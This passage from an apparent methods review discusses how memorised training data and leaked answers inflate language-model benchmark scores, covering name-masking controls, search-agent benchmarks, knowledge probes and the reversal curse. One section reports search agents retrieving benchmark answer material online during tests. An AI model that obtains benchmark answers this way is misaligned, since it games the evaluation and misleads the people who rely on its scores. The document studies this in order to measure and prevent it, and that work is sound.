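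The estimate depends on the two groups being similar. The new texts in the example may be harder, and *ConStat* (2024) warns that a slightly harder comparison set can make a model look contaminated when it is not. The estimate also depends on whether masking lowers the score by a fixed number of points or a fixed share of correct answers. The score on the new texts fell by 19%. If the score on the old texts fell by the same share for reasons other than memory, that would account for about 15 points, leaving 10 for memory instead of 13.

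Sample size also matters. With 200 texts in each group, the margin of error would be about 13 points if the four scores used in the calculation were independent. It would usually be smaller, because each text appears both with and without names.

Wu and colleagues also tested calls from the year before the cutoff, so this calculation can be done with their results. Using placeholders weakened the link with downgrades by 1.4 points after the cutoff and by about 1.8 points before it, so the estimated effect of memory is about 0.4 points. That is small, but the margin of error on each before-and-after comparison was about 3 points, so the data can't rule out a larger effect. They got a similar result when they predicted downgrades within three months, a window that made it more likely that the model had seen the earlier outcomes in training.

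Comparing different models on the same test is less reliable than comparing old and new texts for one model. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tried to group models by whether they could have seen a benchmark in training. In one set of 12 models, 9 of the 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean comparison. A larger set included some models that were old enough, but they were few and weak. The estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K scores was positive with one way of averaging and negative with another.

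Memory can also make the fall in score smaller, if the model still recognises the item. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) damaged programming tasks by adding typos, deleting words or cutting off the end. They used 20 old tasks and 20 published after all five models they tested. With moderate damage, the models lost 49% of their score on the new tasks but only 5% on the old ones. With the heaviest damage, they solved new tasks in none of 900 attempts and old tasks in 122 of 900. All five models solved one old task from the fragment "Given a signed 32-bit integ".

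Successful masking prevents recall, so scores should fall more on items the model remembers than on new ones. If enough recognisable detail survives, as in these programming tasks, scores may fall less on remembered items. A tester who finds that scores fall equally on old and new texts should therefore ask the model to identify the masked texts before concluding that memory played no part.

### People and neutral edits as controls

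Comparing human accuracy before and after masking helps to show whether masking made the text itself harder. For example, the three readers of television scenes lost little accuracy when the characters' names changed, while GPT-4o lost a great deal. But the result can depend on who the readers are.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared models with 50 computer science students from an earlier study. Both had to predict the output of 20 short programs. Renaming the variables and functions in a program does not change what it computes, so nothing essential is lost. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

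| Reader | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Intermediate students | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 |
| Most experienced students | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |

Beginners scored 7.5 points lower with meaningless names, presumably because they relied on the names to guess what a program did. The most experienced students did better without helpful names, although that group was small and its scores may be partly due to chance. A tester would therefore allow for a substantial fall if the control group were beginners, but none if it were experienced students.

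Llama scored almost 8 points higher with meaningless names. Le and colleagues suggest that the change discouraged superficial pattern matching and encouraged deeper reasoning. That would be a distraction effect in code, but the model was wrong more than three-quarters of the time with either set of names, and 20 programs are too few to be confident.

Human averages can also hide large differences between items. In Khouja and colleagues' language-puzzle trial, people did somewhat worse on disguised problems overall. On the problem in Ligurian, a descendant of Latin, they scored 1.9 points higher with the disguise, while the models scored 27.8 points lower. On the problem in Kabyle, people's scores fell by 15.7 points and the models' by only 4.4. Each figure for people compares two groups of about 14, so much of this variation could be due to chance. People also seem to have spent less time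 on the disguised problems, so part of the drop in their scores may reflect reduced effort. That part is a poor guide to how much a model's score should drop.

A neutral edit, which changes the text without removing information, directly tests whether the placeholders themselves lower a model's score. For masked earnings calls, one option would be to keep the placeholders but add a list of what each one stands for. If the score stayed low with all the information available again, the placeholders would be the likely problem.

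Khouja and colleagues ran a similar test on Aya 23, a multilingual model, because unusual spellings can break words into unhelpful pieces. They put a dash between every two letters of the puzzle language. This lowered the score on the original problems from 8.7% to 5.1%, while disguising the language lowered it to 5.0%. The dashes didn't help on disguised problems either, and the researchers conclude that word splitting can't explain the whole fall. But for this model, an edit that hid no letters lowered the score about as much as the disguise did. The dashes may also have made familiar words harder for the model to recognise, so they are not a perfectly neutral edit.

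Test-makers can avoid some of the awkwardness by swapping details between similar texts, as Greve and Sablica (2025) do in *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*. In an earnings call from the chip-maker AMD, the phrase "Financial Analyst Day", the date May 6 and New York together identify the company. Their method could replace the date and place with "Late March" and "Texas" from another company's call. Most of the wording stays the same, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the company much less often after such swaps. However, the swaps make some statements false. This hardly matters for the date of an investor event, but a swapped revenue figure could mislead a model predicting a credit downgrade.

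## Search questions that describe a target without naming it

In the tests described so far, a model can use only the text it is given and what it has memorised. Search benchmarks also let it search the web. Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known one, BrowseComp, in April 2025. Its 1,266 questions describe people, places or things through indirect clues, and a search agent (a language model that can query a search engine and read web pages) has to find the answers.

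Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof explain in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) that the question-writers chose the answer first, then picked properties that together fit nothing else. One question is about a short-lived 1990s television series with one actor who was born in Tennessee, another who was an immigrant from the Caribbean, and a third whose father spent more than three decades in law enforcement. For each question, the writers made sure that another person couldn't answer it within ten minutes and that the models of the time failed too.

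Suppose there were 600 short-lived series in the 1990s, and each clue about the cast fits one in twenty of them. If the clues are independent, the Tennessee clue leaves about 30 series, the Caribbean clue reduces those to one or two, and the third clue almost certainly leaves only the right one. Nobody publishes a list of actors by their fathers' jobs, so someone starting from the clues might have to look up hundreds of casts, while someone who already suspects a particular series has to check only one.

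IRC-Bench requires a model to remember the target, whereas an agent taking BrowseComp could find a target it has never heard of by searching. Few agents could do this at first. Allabadi and colleagues tested three research agents, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, and none answered any of 60 BrowseComp questions. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.2% on BrowseComp, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard.

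### Guessing first and checking afterwards

A model that has memorised many facts about television can skip most of the search. It can recall a series that fits one or two clues, then look up the cast to check the rest. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of four shortcuts in search questions. The other three are a clue that nearly identifies the answer by itself, a single page that confirms several clues, and an exact name or number that an agent can search for directly.

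Deng and colleagues detect guessing by recording whether an agent writes the correct answer before the answer appears in any page it has retrieved. When they tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on OpenSeeker, a public set of search questions, this happened in 20% of the successful runs. Those runs took about 50 retrieval calls on average, but the right answer first appeared, in the model's own text or in a search result, after only two or three rounds. A long search is therefore weak evidence that the answer was hard to find. The 20% figure may be too low, because an agent can search for a guess without writing it down first.

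### Answers without any search

In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many BrowseComp questions models can answer from memory. For these closed-book runs, they removed all tools and told each model to compare the clues with what it knew and to guess if unsure. Each model had four attempts per question, and the question counted as answered if at least one attempt was correct.

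Without search, MiniMax M2.5, an open model, answered 44.5% of the questions in four attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. With search and the same number of attempts, they reached 73.0% and 69.8%. The two models therefore differed much more without search than with it.

Allowing four attempts overstates how well a model can answer from memory. If MiniMax M2.5 answered each question it solved correctly in only one of the four attempts, its success rate on a single attempt would be 11%. But *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got up to 28% of BrowseComp right in a single turn without search. A group of much smaller open models averaged 1.5%.

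A closed-book run doesn't show where a model's knowledge came from. The model may know a great deal about the world, or its training data may have included the benchmark's answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues note in *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) that these answers have leaked into public data. Fan and colleagues emphasise broad knowledge, but that would not obviously explain why MiniMax M2.5, with 230 billion parameters, did more than twice as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion.

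Fan and colleagues then tested six models on BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of the questions with a fixed library of documents. They gave the models a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. Average success fell from 26.1% in the closed-book run to 6.2%, whereas models that relied purely on memory should have done about as well as before. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their guesses and get lost when they find no confirmation.

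Dropping a guess that no document supports can be sensible, though, even if the guess is right. Part of the fall may also come from a difference in instructions. The closed-book prompt asked for an educated guess, while the search prompt used for most models told them to avoid unsupported speculation.

The search records are more direct evidence. Fan and colleagues traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own ideas rather than from something it had read. This share rose as the search went on, even though the agent had more pages to draw on. When a search returned a document supporting the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

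### Questions about the last 90 days

To keep models from relying on memory, Fan and colleagues wrote LiveBrowseComp, a benchmark of 335 questions that depend on facts from the 90 days before they built it. They took events from six databases covering news, films and television, video games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes. They dropped widely reported events, which models might pick up in later rounds of training, and answers that could still change, such as box-office totals.

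Annotators then wrote questions in the style of BrowseComp. In one, the target is a film that two companies made together. One company takes its name from a budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero, and the other has a five-letter name. The film is about diaspora and the search for home, and its director also plays the lead. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

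Reviewers searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and discarded a question if they found replacements for all of them. But only one clue has to be recent, so the target itself may be older. Another answer is WorkTime, a program with a newly disclosed security flaw. A model that already knew the program might guess it from the clues about its name and its Canadian maker. Such correct guesses must be rare, because every model scored below 2% without search.

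With search, the models did much worse than on BrowseComp. These are the scores of seven of the 11 models, averaged over four attempts:

| Model | BrowseComp (%) | LiveBrowseComp (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |
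| GLM-5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |

Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of remembered answers, since people found the two benchmarks about equally hard. Searchers who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up solved 30% on BrowseComp and 31% on LiveBrowseComp. This is good evidence against a general difference in difficulty, but it doesn't rule out differences that affect only the agents, which all used the same search service and may have had trouble finding new, obscure pages with it. The BrowseComp scores for Seed 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 match figures their developers published, so some models may have used different search software on the two benchmarks.

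The researchers also conclude that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. But most of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. Among the other ten models, the rank correlation is about 0.92, and the same three models lead both lists. So for most models, recent questions changed the scores far more than the order.

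### When the answers are on the web

An agent can also get a BrowseComp question right by finding the benchmark's own answer online. Pang and colleagues call this external leakage, as distinct from internal leakage, where a model has memorised benchmark material in training. A closed-book run may reveal internal leakage but can't detect external leakage, because the agent has no web access.

To find external leakage, they used software to flag runs in which an agent looked up benchmark material. A language model then checked whether the content the agent received closely matched the question. They then blocked the known sources, restricted the agents' access to local files and measured accuracy again.

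| Agent | Runs that reached for benchmark material (%) | Accuracy before blocking (%) | Accuracy after blocking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 63.4 | 58.3 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 68.6 | 65.9 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 71.3 | 70.8 |

On the affected questions, Agents-A1's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 46.5%. It could still answer almost half of them without the leaked material, which is why the overall losses are smaller than the shares of affected runs. But blocking works only for sources the testers know about, and copies can spread widely. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mainly medical questions, many of which also appear on exam-preparation sites and forums. They estimate that such leaks raise scores by up to 4%.

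External leakage therefore seems to explain only a few points of most agents' scores. Answers a model can give without searching may account for much more, although it might have found many of them by searching too.

### Whether guessing is a fault

Someone trying to remember a film will often guess a title and check the cast, which is quicker than going through every film of the period. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) deliberately uses this approach. One agent proposes answers to BrowseComp questions, and a second uses search to check them and rate its confidence. The method exploits the fact that BrowseComp's writers aimed for answers that are much easier to check than to find. This is a reasonable approach for a user who only wants the right answer.

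Guessing becomes a problem when the agent checks its guess carelessly. *FALCA* (2026) notes that BrowseComp questions often require an agent to rule out candidates that fit only some of the clues. An agent that stops after confirming the actors from Tennessee and the Caribbean may name the wrong series.

A model can also guess well by combining all the clues, which IRC-Bench is meant to reward. But a good guess still makes the model's BrowseComp score a weaker measure of how well it would search for something it has never heard of, such as a company founded last month. The score measures both knowledge and search, in proportions that differ between models.

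Checking an agent's sources does not show whether it inferred an answer from context or remembered it. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes such a check for a different set of web tasks. Evaluators retrieve the pages an agent visited and determine whether its answer could have come from them. An agent that guessed the answer first and found a supporting page afterwards would pass.

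Test-makers can instead remove questions whose answers models already know. For *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues wrote 500 questions in 13 languages and gave them to seven models without internet access. At least one model answered 121 of them correctly. The researchers removed the 54 that two or more models got right, and another 23 that only one got right but whose answers were too specific for a lucky guess. That left 423 questions, including 44 that one model had answered correctly offline, possibly by luck.

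This filter doesn't require recent facts, but it works only for knowledge that the chosen models have. The seven included two Gemini models and none of the GPT-5.6 models that Aji and colleagues later tested, so questions that only GPT-5.6 could answer from memory would have stayed in. A Gemini model still had the highest score, 31.7%. A later model with broader knowledge may also answer questions that all seven missed.

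### What it costs to stay recent

Questions about recent facts can become answerable from memory when developers train new models on later data. A model whose training data end in 2025 won't remember a film from March 2026, but a model released a year later might. Publishing the questions also risks putting copies with answers into training data. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the 90-day limit is approximate, because models have different knowledge cutoffs and some facts leak early.

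Replacing the questions takes a lot of work. For LiveBrowseComp, three people tried to solve each question, and the researchers dropped any that someone solved within 30 minutes. If each person spent the full 30 minutes on every question they kept, this check alone took about 500 hours, or $4,800 at the reported pay of $9.60 an hour. This estimate excludes writing the questions, the other checks and any work on rejected questions.

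Wang and colleagues automated the process for EvoBrowseComp. Their agents search the web for facts from 2026, combine them into questions and discard clues that are too well known. Producing 400 English and 400 Chinese questions took about 40,000 hours of processor time on specialised chips, 57,000 searches and 64,000 page visits. People checked a sample of 400 questions, and 87.8% passed every check. Because generating questions takes so many resources and new facts are scarce, the researchers plan to update the benchmark only once a year.

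Their questions may also mix new facts with older ones, but the answer must depend on a new one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% on the English questions with search and 9.0% without it. On the Chinese questions, it scored 38.3% with search and 14.0% without. Both scores without search are well above those on LiveBrowseComp, where every model scored below 2%, though the models tested differ.

At each update, Wang and colleagues plan to give the old questions to the most advanced models without search and remove any that most of those models answer correctly. A question whose answer only one strong model knows from memory would stay in and continue to favour that model. Replacing questions also makes scores from different years hard to compare, because the new set may be easier or harder. To find out whether agents have improved, testers would have to run older agents on the new questions too.

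## Measuring knowledge and inference separately

A model that can't name Kenneth Arrow from the passage about a doctoral adviser may have learned too little about him, or it may have learned a lot about him but failed to connect the cues. The item is marked wrong in both cases. Wang and colleagues note the same two causes of failure in their study of knowledge and reasoning in benchmarks generally.

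Aperstein and colleagues present IRC-Bench as a test of whether models can combine cues, but they also suggest using it to measure what models know about regional, historical and marginalised people and places. A single score can't measure both. They suggest that GPT-4o scored low on people because the cues about them are often less distinctive and the people are more likely to be obscure. The first reason is about the passages and the second is about the model's knowledge. Asking GPT-4o about each person by name would have helped to separate the two reasons, but they report no such check.

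### Asking for each fact directly

A knowledge probe is a closed-book question about one fact, such as where Kenneth Arrow taught in 1956. Other probes should state a fact and require the name as the answer.

Models can answer the same question differently on different tries, so the tester needs a rule for when a fact counts as known. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) samples ten answers, groups the equivalent ones, and counts the fact as known if no wrong answer is more frequent than the correct one. Calderon and colleagues use a stricter rule. They ask four questions about each fact, two in each direction, and sample eight answers to each question. They count the fact as known only if more than half of the gradable answers to each question are correct. A model that gives the right answer four times out of ten and six different wrong answers passes the first rule but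 would fail a majority rule.

The stricter rule leaves fewer targets, and probably better-known ones, so the model is likely to score higher on them. Testers should therefore choose the rule before they see the scores.

Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between questions close to the source text and more natural rewordings, and found no significant differences. A tester with a limited budget can therefore skip the rewordings and spend the money on testing the two directions.

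The cost is manageable, at roughly $900 per model. The IRC-Bench test set has 4,633 passages, so four cues per passage, with a question in each direction for each cue, would make about 37,000 questions. The estimate uses the same rate as Calderon and colleagues, who put a full profile of a leading model at about $500 for 21,500 questions.

The tester has to check which facts are known to the same version of the model that takes the test, because further training can make facts inaccessible. In Karmim and colleagues' experiment with invented people, the model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about the held-out people after training on one mixture of text, but only 40% after training on another. A tester who checked only the first version could wrongly blame the second version's errors on poor inference.

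### The reversal curse

Both directions are necessary because a model that can recall a fact from a name often can't recall the name from the fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Reversal Curse* by training GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. Some sentences gave the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of..."), and others gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, always in the same order.

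| Order in training | Questions in the same order (%) | Questions in the reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

After training on text that put the name before the description, GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name when prompted with the description. Larger models, more data and extra examples in both orders did not help.

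Berglund and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on real people. It named a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked about the same pairs from the parent's side, GPT-4 named the child only 33% of the time, even though they counted one correct answer in ten tries as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. Part of the gap may come from training that discourages models from identifying private individuals, but older models without that training showed a gap too.

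*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled training data to separate word order from meaning. It attributes the failures to the word order of the facts in the training data, not to difficulty with inverse relations such as parent and child. When the training data included facts in both orders, the gap almost disappeared.

Changes to training can also help. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50% by changing its fine-tuning data. But in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) report measurements suggesting that models trained with methods that reduce the curse store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. If so, a correct answer in one direction remains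 weak evidence about the other.

The gap is smaller in current models, and it seems to be a problem of recall. When Calderon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, none of their 13 models did clearly worse in the reverse direction, and nine did better. The models could recognise names they had failed to produce.

### Questions that lead from fact to name

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that a reversed question, made by swapping the two halves of a fact, may test something the original fact doesn't support. For example, Kenneth Arrow taught at a Californian university in 1956, but so did thousands of other people, so "Who taught at a Californian university in 1956?" has no single answer.

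This problem is unavoidable in identification tests. If a target is non-local, no single sentence identifies it, so a question based on one cue will usually have many correct answers. Including all the cues leaves one answer, but the question is then the test item in another form.

One solution is to use an identifying fact from outside the passage, such as by asking which economist proved the impossibility theorem about voting systems. A model that answers "Kenneth Arrow" can produce his name from a description. If it also correctly answers the name-to-fact questions about the cues, it has the knowledge that the item requires. Failing to name him from the passage then suggests that the model failed at some step between reading the cues and producing the name.

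If the model has memorised the facts in the cues but can't produce the name from any description, the problem is recall. Offering the name among several options would test whether the model can identify it. Multiple choice shouldn't replace the open question, because it would hide the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester gives a model an identification test with 1,000 items, each about a different target, and also runs knowledge probes and the single-sentence test. The numbers in this example are invented.

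| Items | Number | Solved with the full passage |
|---|---|---|
| Target known, one sentence is enough | 230 | 230 |
| Target known, no single sentence is enough | 270 | 150 |
| Target not known | 500 | 20 |
| All items | 1,000 | 400 |

The overall score of 40% measures how often the model returns the right names on this collection of items, however it arrives at them. That may be what matters to an archive that wants to index its interviews. But half of the items are about targets the model doesn't know, so the score would have been higher for the same model if the test-maker had chosen more famous people.

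The model solves 380 of the 500 items whose targets it knows, or 76%. Restricting the test to known targets removes most of the effect of missing knowledge, but the model needed only one sentence for 230 of those answers. On the other 270 items, where no single sentence was enough for it, the model gets 150 right, or 56%. This figure comes closest to measuring how well the model combines scattered cues.

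A second model could have the same overall score for a different reason. It might know 800 targets and solve 390 of the items about them, again 230 from one sentence, plus 10 of the 200 items about unknown targets, for a total of 400. Of the 570 items about known targets that it can't solve from one sentence, it would solve 160, or 28%. A reader who saw only the overall scores, both 40%, couldn't tell that the second model knows far more than the first but combines cues much less successfully.

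The 56% may be slightly too high, because the first model solved 20 items about targets it supposedly didn't know, through leaks, lucky guesses or knowledge that the probes missed. If leaks and guesses also produce the right answer 4% of the time on the 270 items, the corrected figure is about 54%. The margin of error is about six points, compared with three for the overall score, because the figure is based on fewer items.

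The two models are also hard to compare because the 270 items for the first and the 570 for the second are different sets, and the second set may include harder passages about more obscure people. A fairer comparison would use only items whose targets both models know and that neither model solves from one sentence. As with any partial-input test, a shortcut that needs two sentences would still count as a success.

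### Recall as a matter of degree

Instead of sorting targets into known and unknown, a tester can measure how strongly a model commits to an answer. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed this method for share prices. (An earlier version, the source of the Kodak example, had the title *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*.) The model sees only a company and a date, and the measure is the probability it gives to answers other than "unknown":

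recall = P(up) + P(down) = 1 − P(unknown)

The second equality is approximate because the model can assign a little probability to other words. The researchers read these probabilities before the model chooses a word, so the method works only if the developer makes them available.

In a revised version from June 2026, Gao and colleagues applied the measure to 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For about 42% of the headlines, the model put essentially all the probability on "unknown", and for about 23% the recall measure was at least 0.95. Across 7,806 queries about 2024, after the model's December 2023 knowledge cutoff, the highest value was below 0.0001, so the measure evidently depends on what the model saw in training.

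To check whether the model's answers were also right, Gao and colleagues subtracted P(down) from P(up) and compared the difference with actual returns. The difference predicted the next day's return where recall was above the median, but not where recall was below it.

They then tested whether this memory affects forecasts. The model rated each headline as good, neutral or bad for the share price. A rating one step higher predicted a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when recall was zero, and 0.30 points higher when recall was one. They take the difference as a sign that remembered outcomes contaminate the ratings, though their test can't measure how large the contamination is.

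The link between recall and accuracy may have another explanation. Models probably remember days with major news about a company, and headlines on those days may be better guides to share prices even for a reader with no memory of the outcome. Gao and colleagues report that the link was no longer significant after the cutoff, but recall hardly varied in that period, so their regression had almost no chance of finding one. Comparing days with heavy and light news coverage after the cutoff would be more informative. If ratings are also more accurate on days with heavy coverage, memory isn't needed to explain the earlier result.

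The same kind of query could test whether a model remembers the source of a hidden-name item. For an IRC-Bench interview, the tester would give the model the narrator's name and the archive, but not the passage, and ask whether the narrator mentions Kenneth Arrow. The model could answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". Half of the questions should be about equally plausible people whom the narrator never mentions, since a model could guess that a game theorist in California knew Arrow. If the model rarely answers "unknown" and its other answers are usually right, it probably remembers the interview.

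### When the model has seen the answer

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that no such test can validate a model's forecast of past events. The researcher wants to know what a model trained only on information up to a certain date would have predicted. But the available model has also learned what happened later, and the researcher can only tell it to ignore that.

Suppose such a model, told to use only information from before 2008, predicts that house prices will fall. A model trained only on earlier text might have made the same prediction, in which case the instruction may have worked. But the earlier model might instead have predicted a rise, and the current model would then be repeating what it knows about the crash. The output is the same in both cases. A wrong prediction wouldn't show that the instruction worked either, because the model may be imitating what people believed at the time.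 Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that forecasting skill is "non-identified", meaning that no number of outputs can determine it. They extend the argument to models fine-tuned to forget later events, since a model that has forgotten something can behave identically to one that has learned to hide it.

The proof allows any relationship between the model's answers and those of the hypothetical earlier model. The outputs become informative if we make some assumptions about what is plausible, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues do themselves. When GPT-4o was told to ignore everything after 2010, it remained almost perfectly accurate about economic growth until its real knowledge cutoff, when its accuracy fell to 40%. They infer that it did not follow the instruction, which is reasonable only because nobody forecasts growth with near-perfect accuracy.

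An identification test excludes much less knowledge. The model may use what it knows about Arrow's career and prize, but not any memory of the interview itself. The tester therefore wants to know how the model would answer if it had learned everything except that interview. The argument still applies to a single correct answer, because a model that read the interview in training would give the same answer as one that worked out the name. Models could have read the IRC-Bench interviews in training, because the transcripts come from public archives.

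But the tester, unlike the economist, can write a new passage about the same target. The economist can't create another 2008 crash with an unknown outcome, and has to wait for new events. Arrow's life is already in the training data, so a passage written about him today is an unseen text about a known target. If the writer works from facts about Arrow and not from existing interviews, the model can't get the answer by recalling the source.

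The test needs many new passages. Lopez-Lira and colleagues criticise studies that report results on old data and check them against a small set of newer data, because a small set can easily miss a substantial effect of memory. If a model scored 35% on 100 new passages, the margin of error would be about nine points, so the tester could not distinguish that score from 40% on the old passages. The main result should come from the new passages. The tester also needs the conditional score, because results on new passages alone would not show whether the model combined the cues or reacted to one of them.

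A reading test is closer to the economist's situation, because the model shouldn't use any remembered fact about the target. Lopez-Lira and colleagues consider it relatively safe to have models extract names, dates and reported figures from old documents, since later events don't change the right answer. That is fine for someone who only needs the figures, but a reading test has to distinguish a model that remembers the figure from one that finds it in the passage, and both will be correct. Rewriting the passage doesn't solve this if the facts stay the same.

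### Models trained without names

Another option for reading tests is to compare an ordinary model with one that never learned facts about named things. *Knowledgeless Language Models* describes how to train such models. Software finds the names in every training document and replaces each with a placeholder, such as PERSON184. A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document but can have a different one in another document. The software leaves numbers and dates unchanged.

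Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same design on the same text, one with names and one without. The models had between 135 million and 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers then fine-tuned both models in each pair on every task. For the model trained without names, software replaced the names in the question and any supplied text, then restored them in the answer.

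Without supplied text, the models trained without names answered 0.4% to 3.9% of questions correctly on two factual question sets, while the ordinary models answered 11% to 40%. With the relevant text, the models trained without names did slightly better than their counterparts. For one pair with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy on SQuAD, a test of questions about Wikipedia passages, was 59.8% for the model trained without names and 55.9% for the ordinary model.

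The amount of memorised knowledge depended on how many names the researchers replaced:

| Share of detected names replaced in training | Accuracy without supplied text (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.1 |
| Half | 20.9 |
| Three-quarters | 9.0 |
| All | 2.9 |

Over the same range, average accuracy with supplied text rose by five points. Removing names only late in training was much less effective. An ordinary model still answered 28.5% of the closed-book questions after further training on text without names.

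A nameless model could help check the items in a reading test. If it answers a question correctly from the passage, the passage evidently contains enough information. If only the ordinary model succeeds, the question may require memorised facts. In an identification test, the nameless model should almost never produce the target's name, so frequent success would suggest leaks.

Failures would be harder to interpret, because a model this small may be unable to follow a difficult passage. The right comparison is therefore with its ordinary counterpart, and the result may not apply to a leading model. The training text also still contained some names, because the software missed an estimated 10% to 13% of mentions. A description such as "the 44th President" can also identify someone without a name.

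### Inventing the targets

A tester can also give every model the same knowledge by inventing the targets and describing them in the prompt. Suppose the prompt introduces 20 fictional economists, with each one's university, research field and prizes. A passage then describes one of them without naming them. Several economists match each cue, but only one matches every cue. No model can have learned about these people in training, and a random guess would be right 5% of the time.

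The reversal curse shouldn't interfere, because Berglund and colleagues found that models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt. But the passage should paraphrase the facts, or a model could succeed by matching words. For example, if the description uses the term "game theory", the passage could say that the economist studied how people bargain.

This design tests whether a model can combine cues when it is given the facts, but not whether it can recall a name from those cues. A model might do well with the fictional economists and still fail to name Kenneth Arrow, because it has no list to consult when the target is real.

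A poor result with invented targets is also ambiguous. Gu and colleagues point out that the reasoning may be too difficult, or the model may lack background knowledge that it normally relies on. Their paired documents with real and invented names address this problem, and they call the difference in scores the knowledge advantage:

knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

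Related names were changed together to keep the versions comparable. When Toronto became Metrovale, the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale, so a model could still infer that the university was in Metrovale.

Supplying documents doesn't always reduce the advantage. When GPT-5-mini could search the documents once before answering, the advantage was 4.0 points larger than without documents, partly because the search system found fewer of the right documents in the invented world. When the model could alternate between searching and reasoning, the advantage was 5.2 points smaller than without documents.

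Models also keep using memory when they have text to read. In another task, they had to get from one page to another by following links. When GPT-5-mini had real names and the full text of each page, 35% of its steps mentioned people or places it had not yet seen on any page. This never happened with invented names.

An identification test could therefore use three versions of each item: a real target with no facts supplied, the same target with the facts in the prompt, and an invented target with equivalent facts. If a model fails only when no facts are supplied, it can combine the cues but doesn't know the facts or can't recall the name from them. If it can identify the real target from supplied facts but not the invented one, it is probably still relying on what it remembers about the real person.
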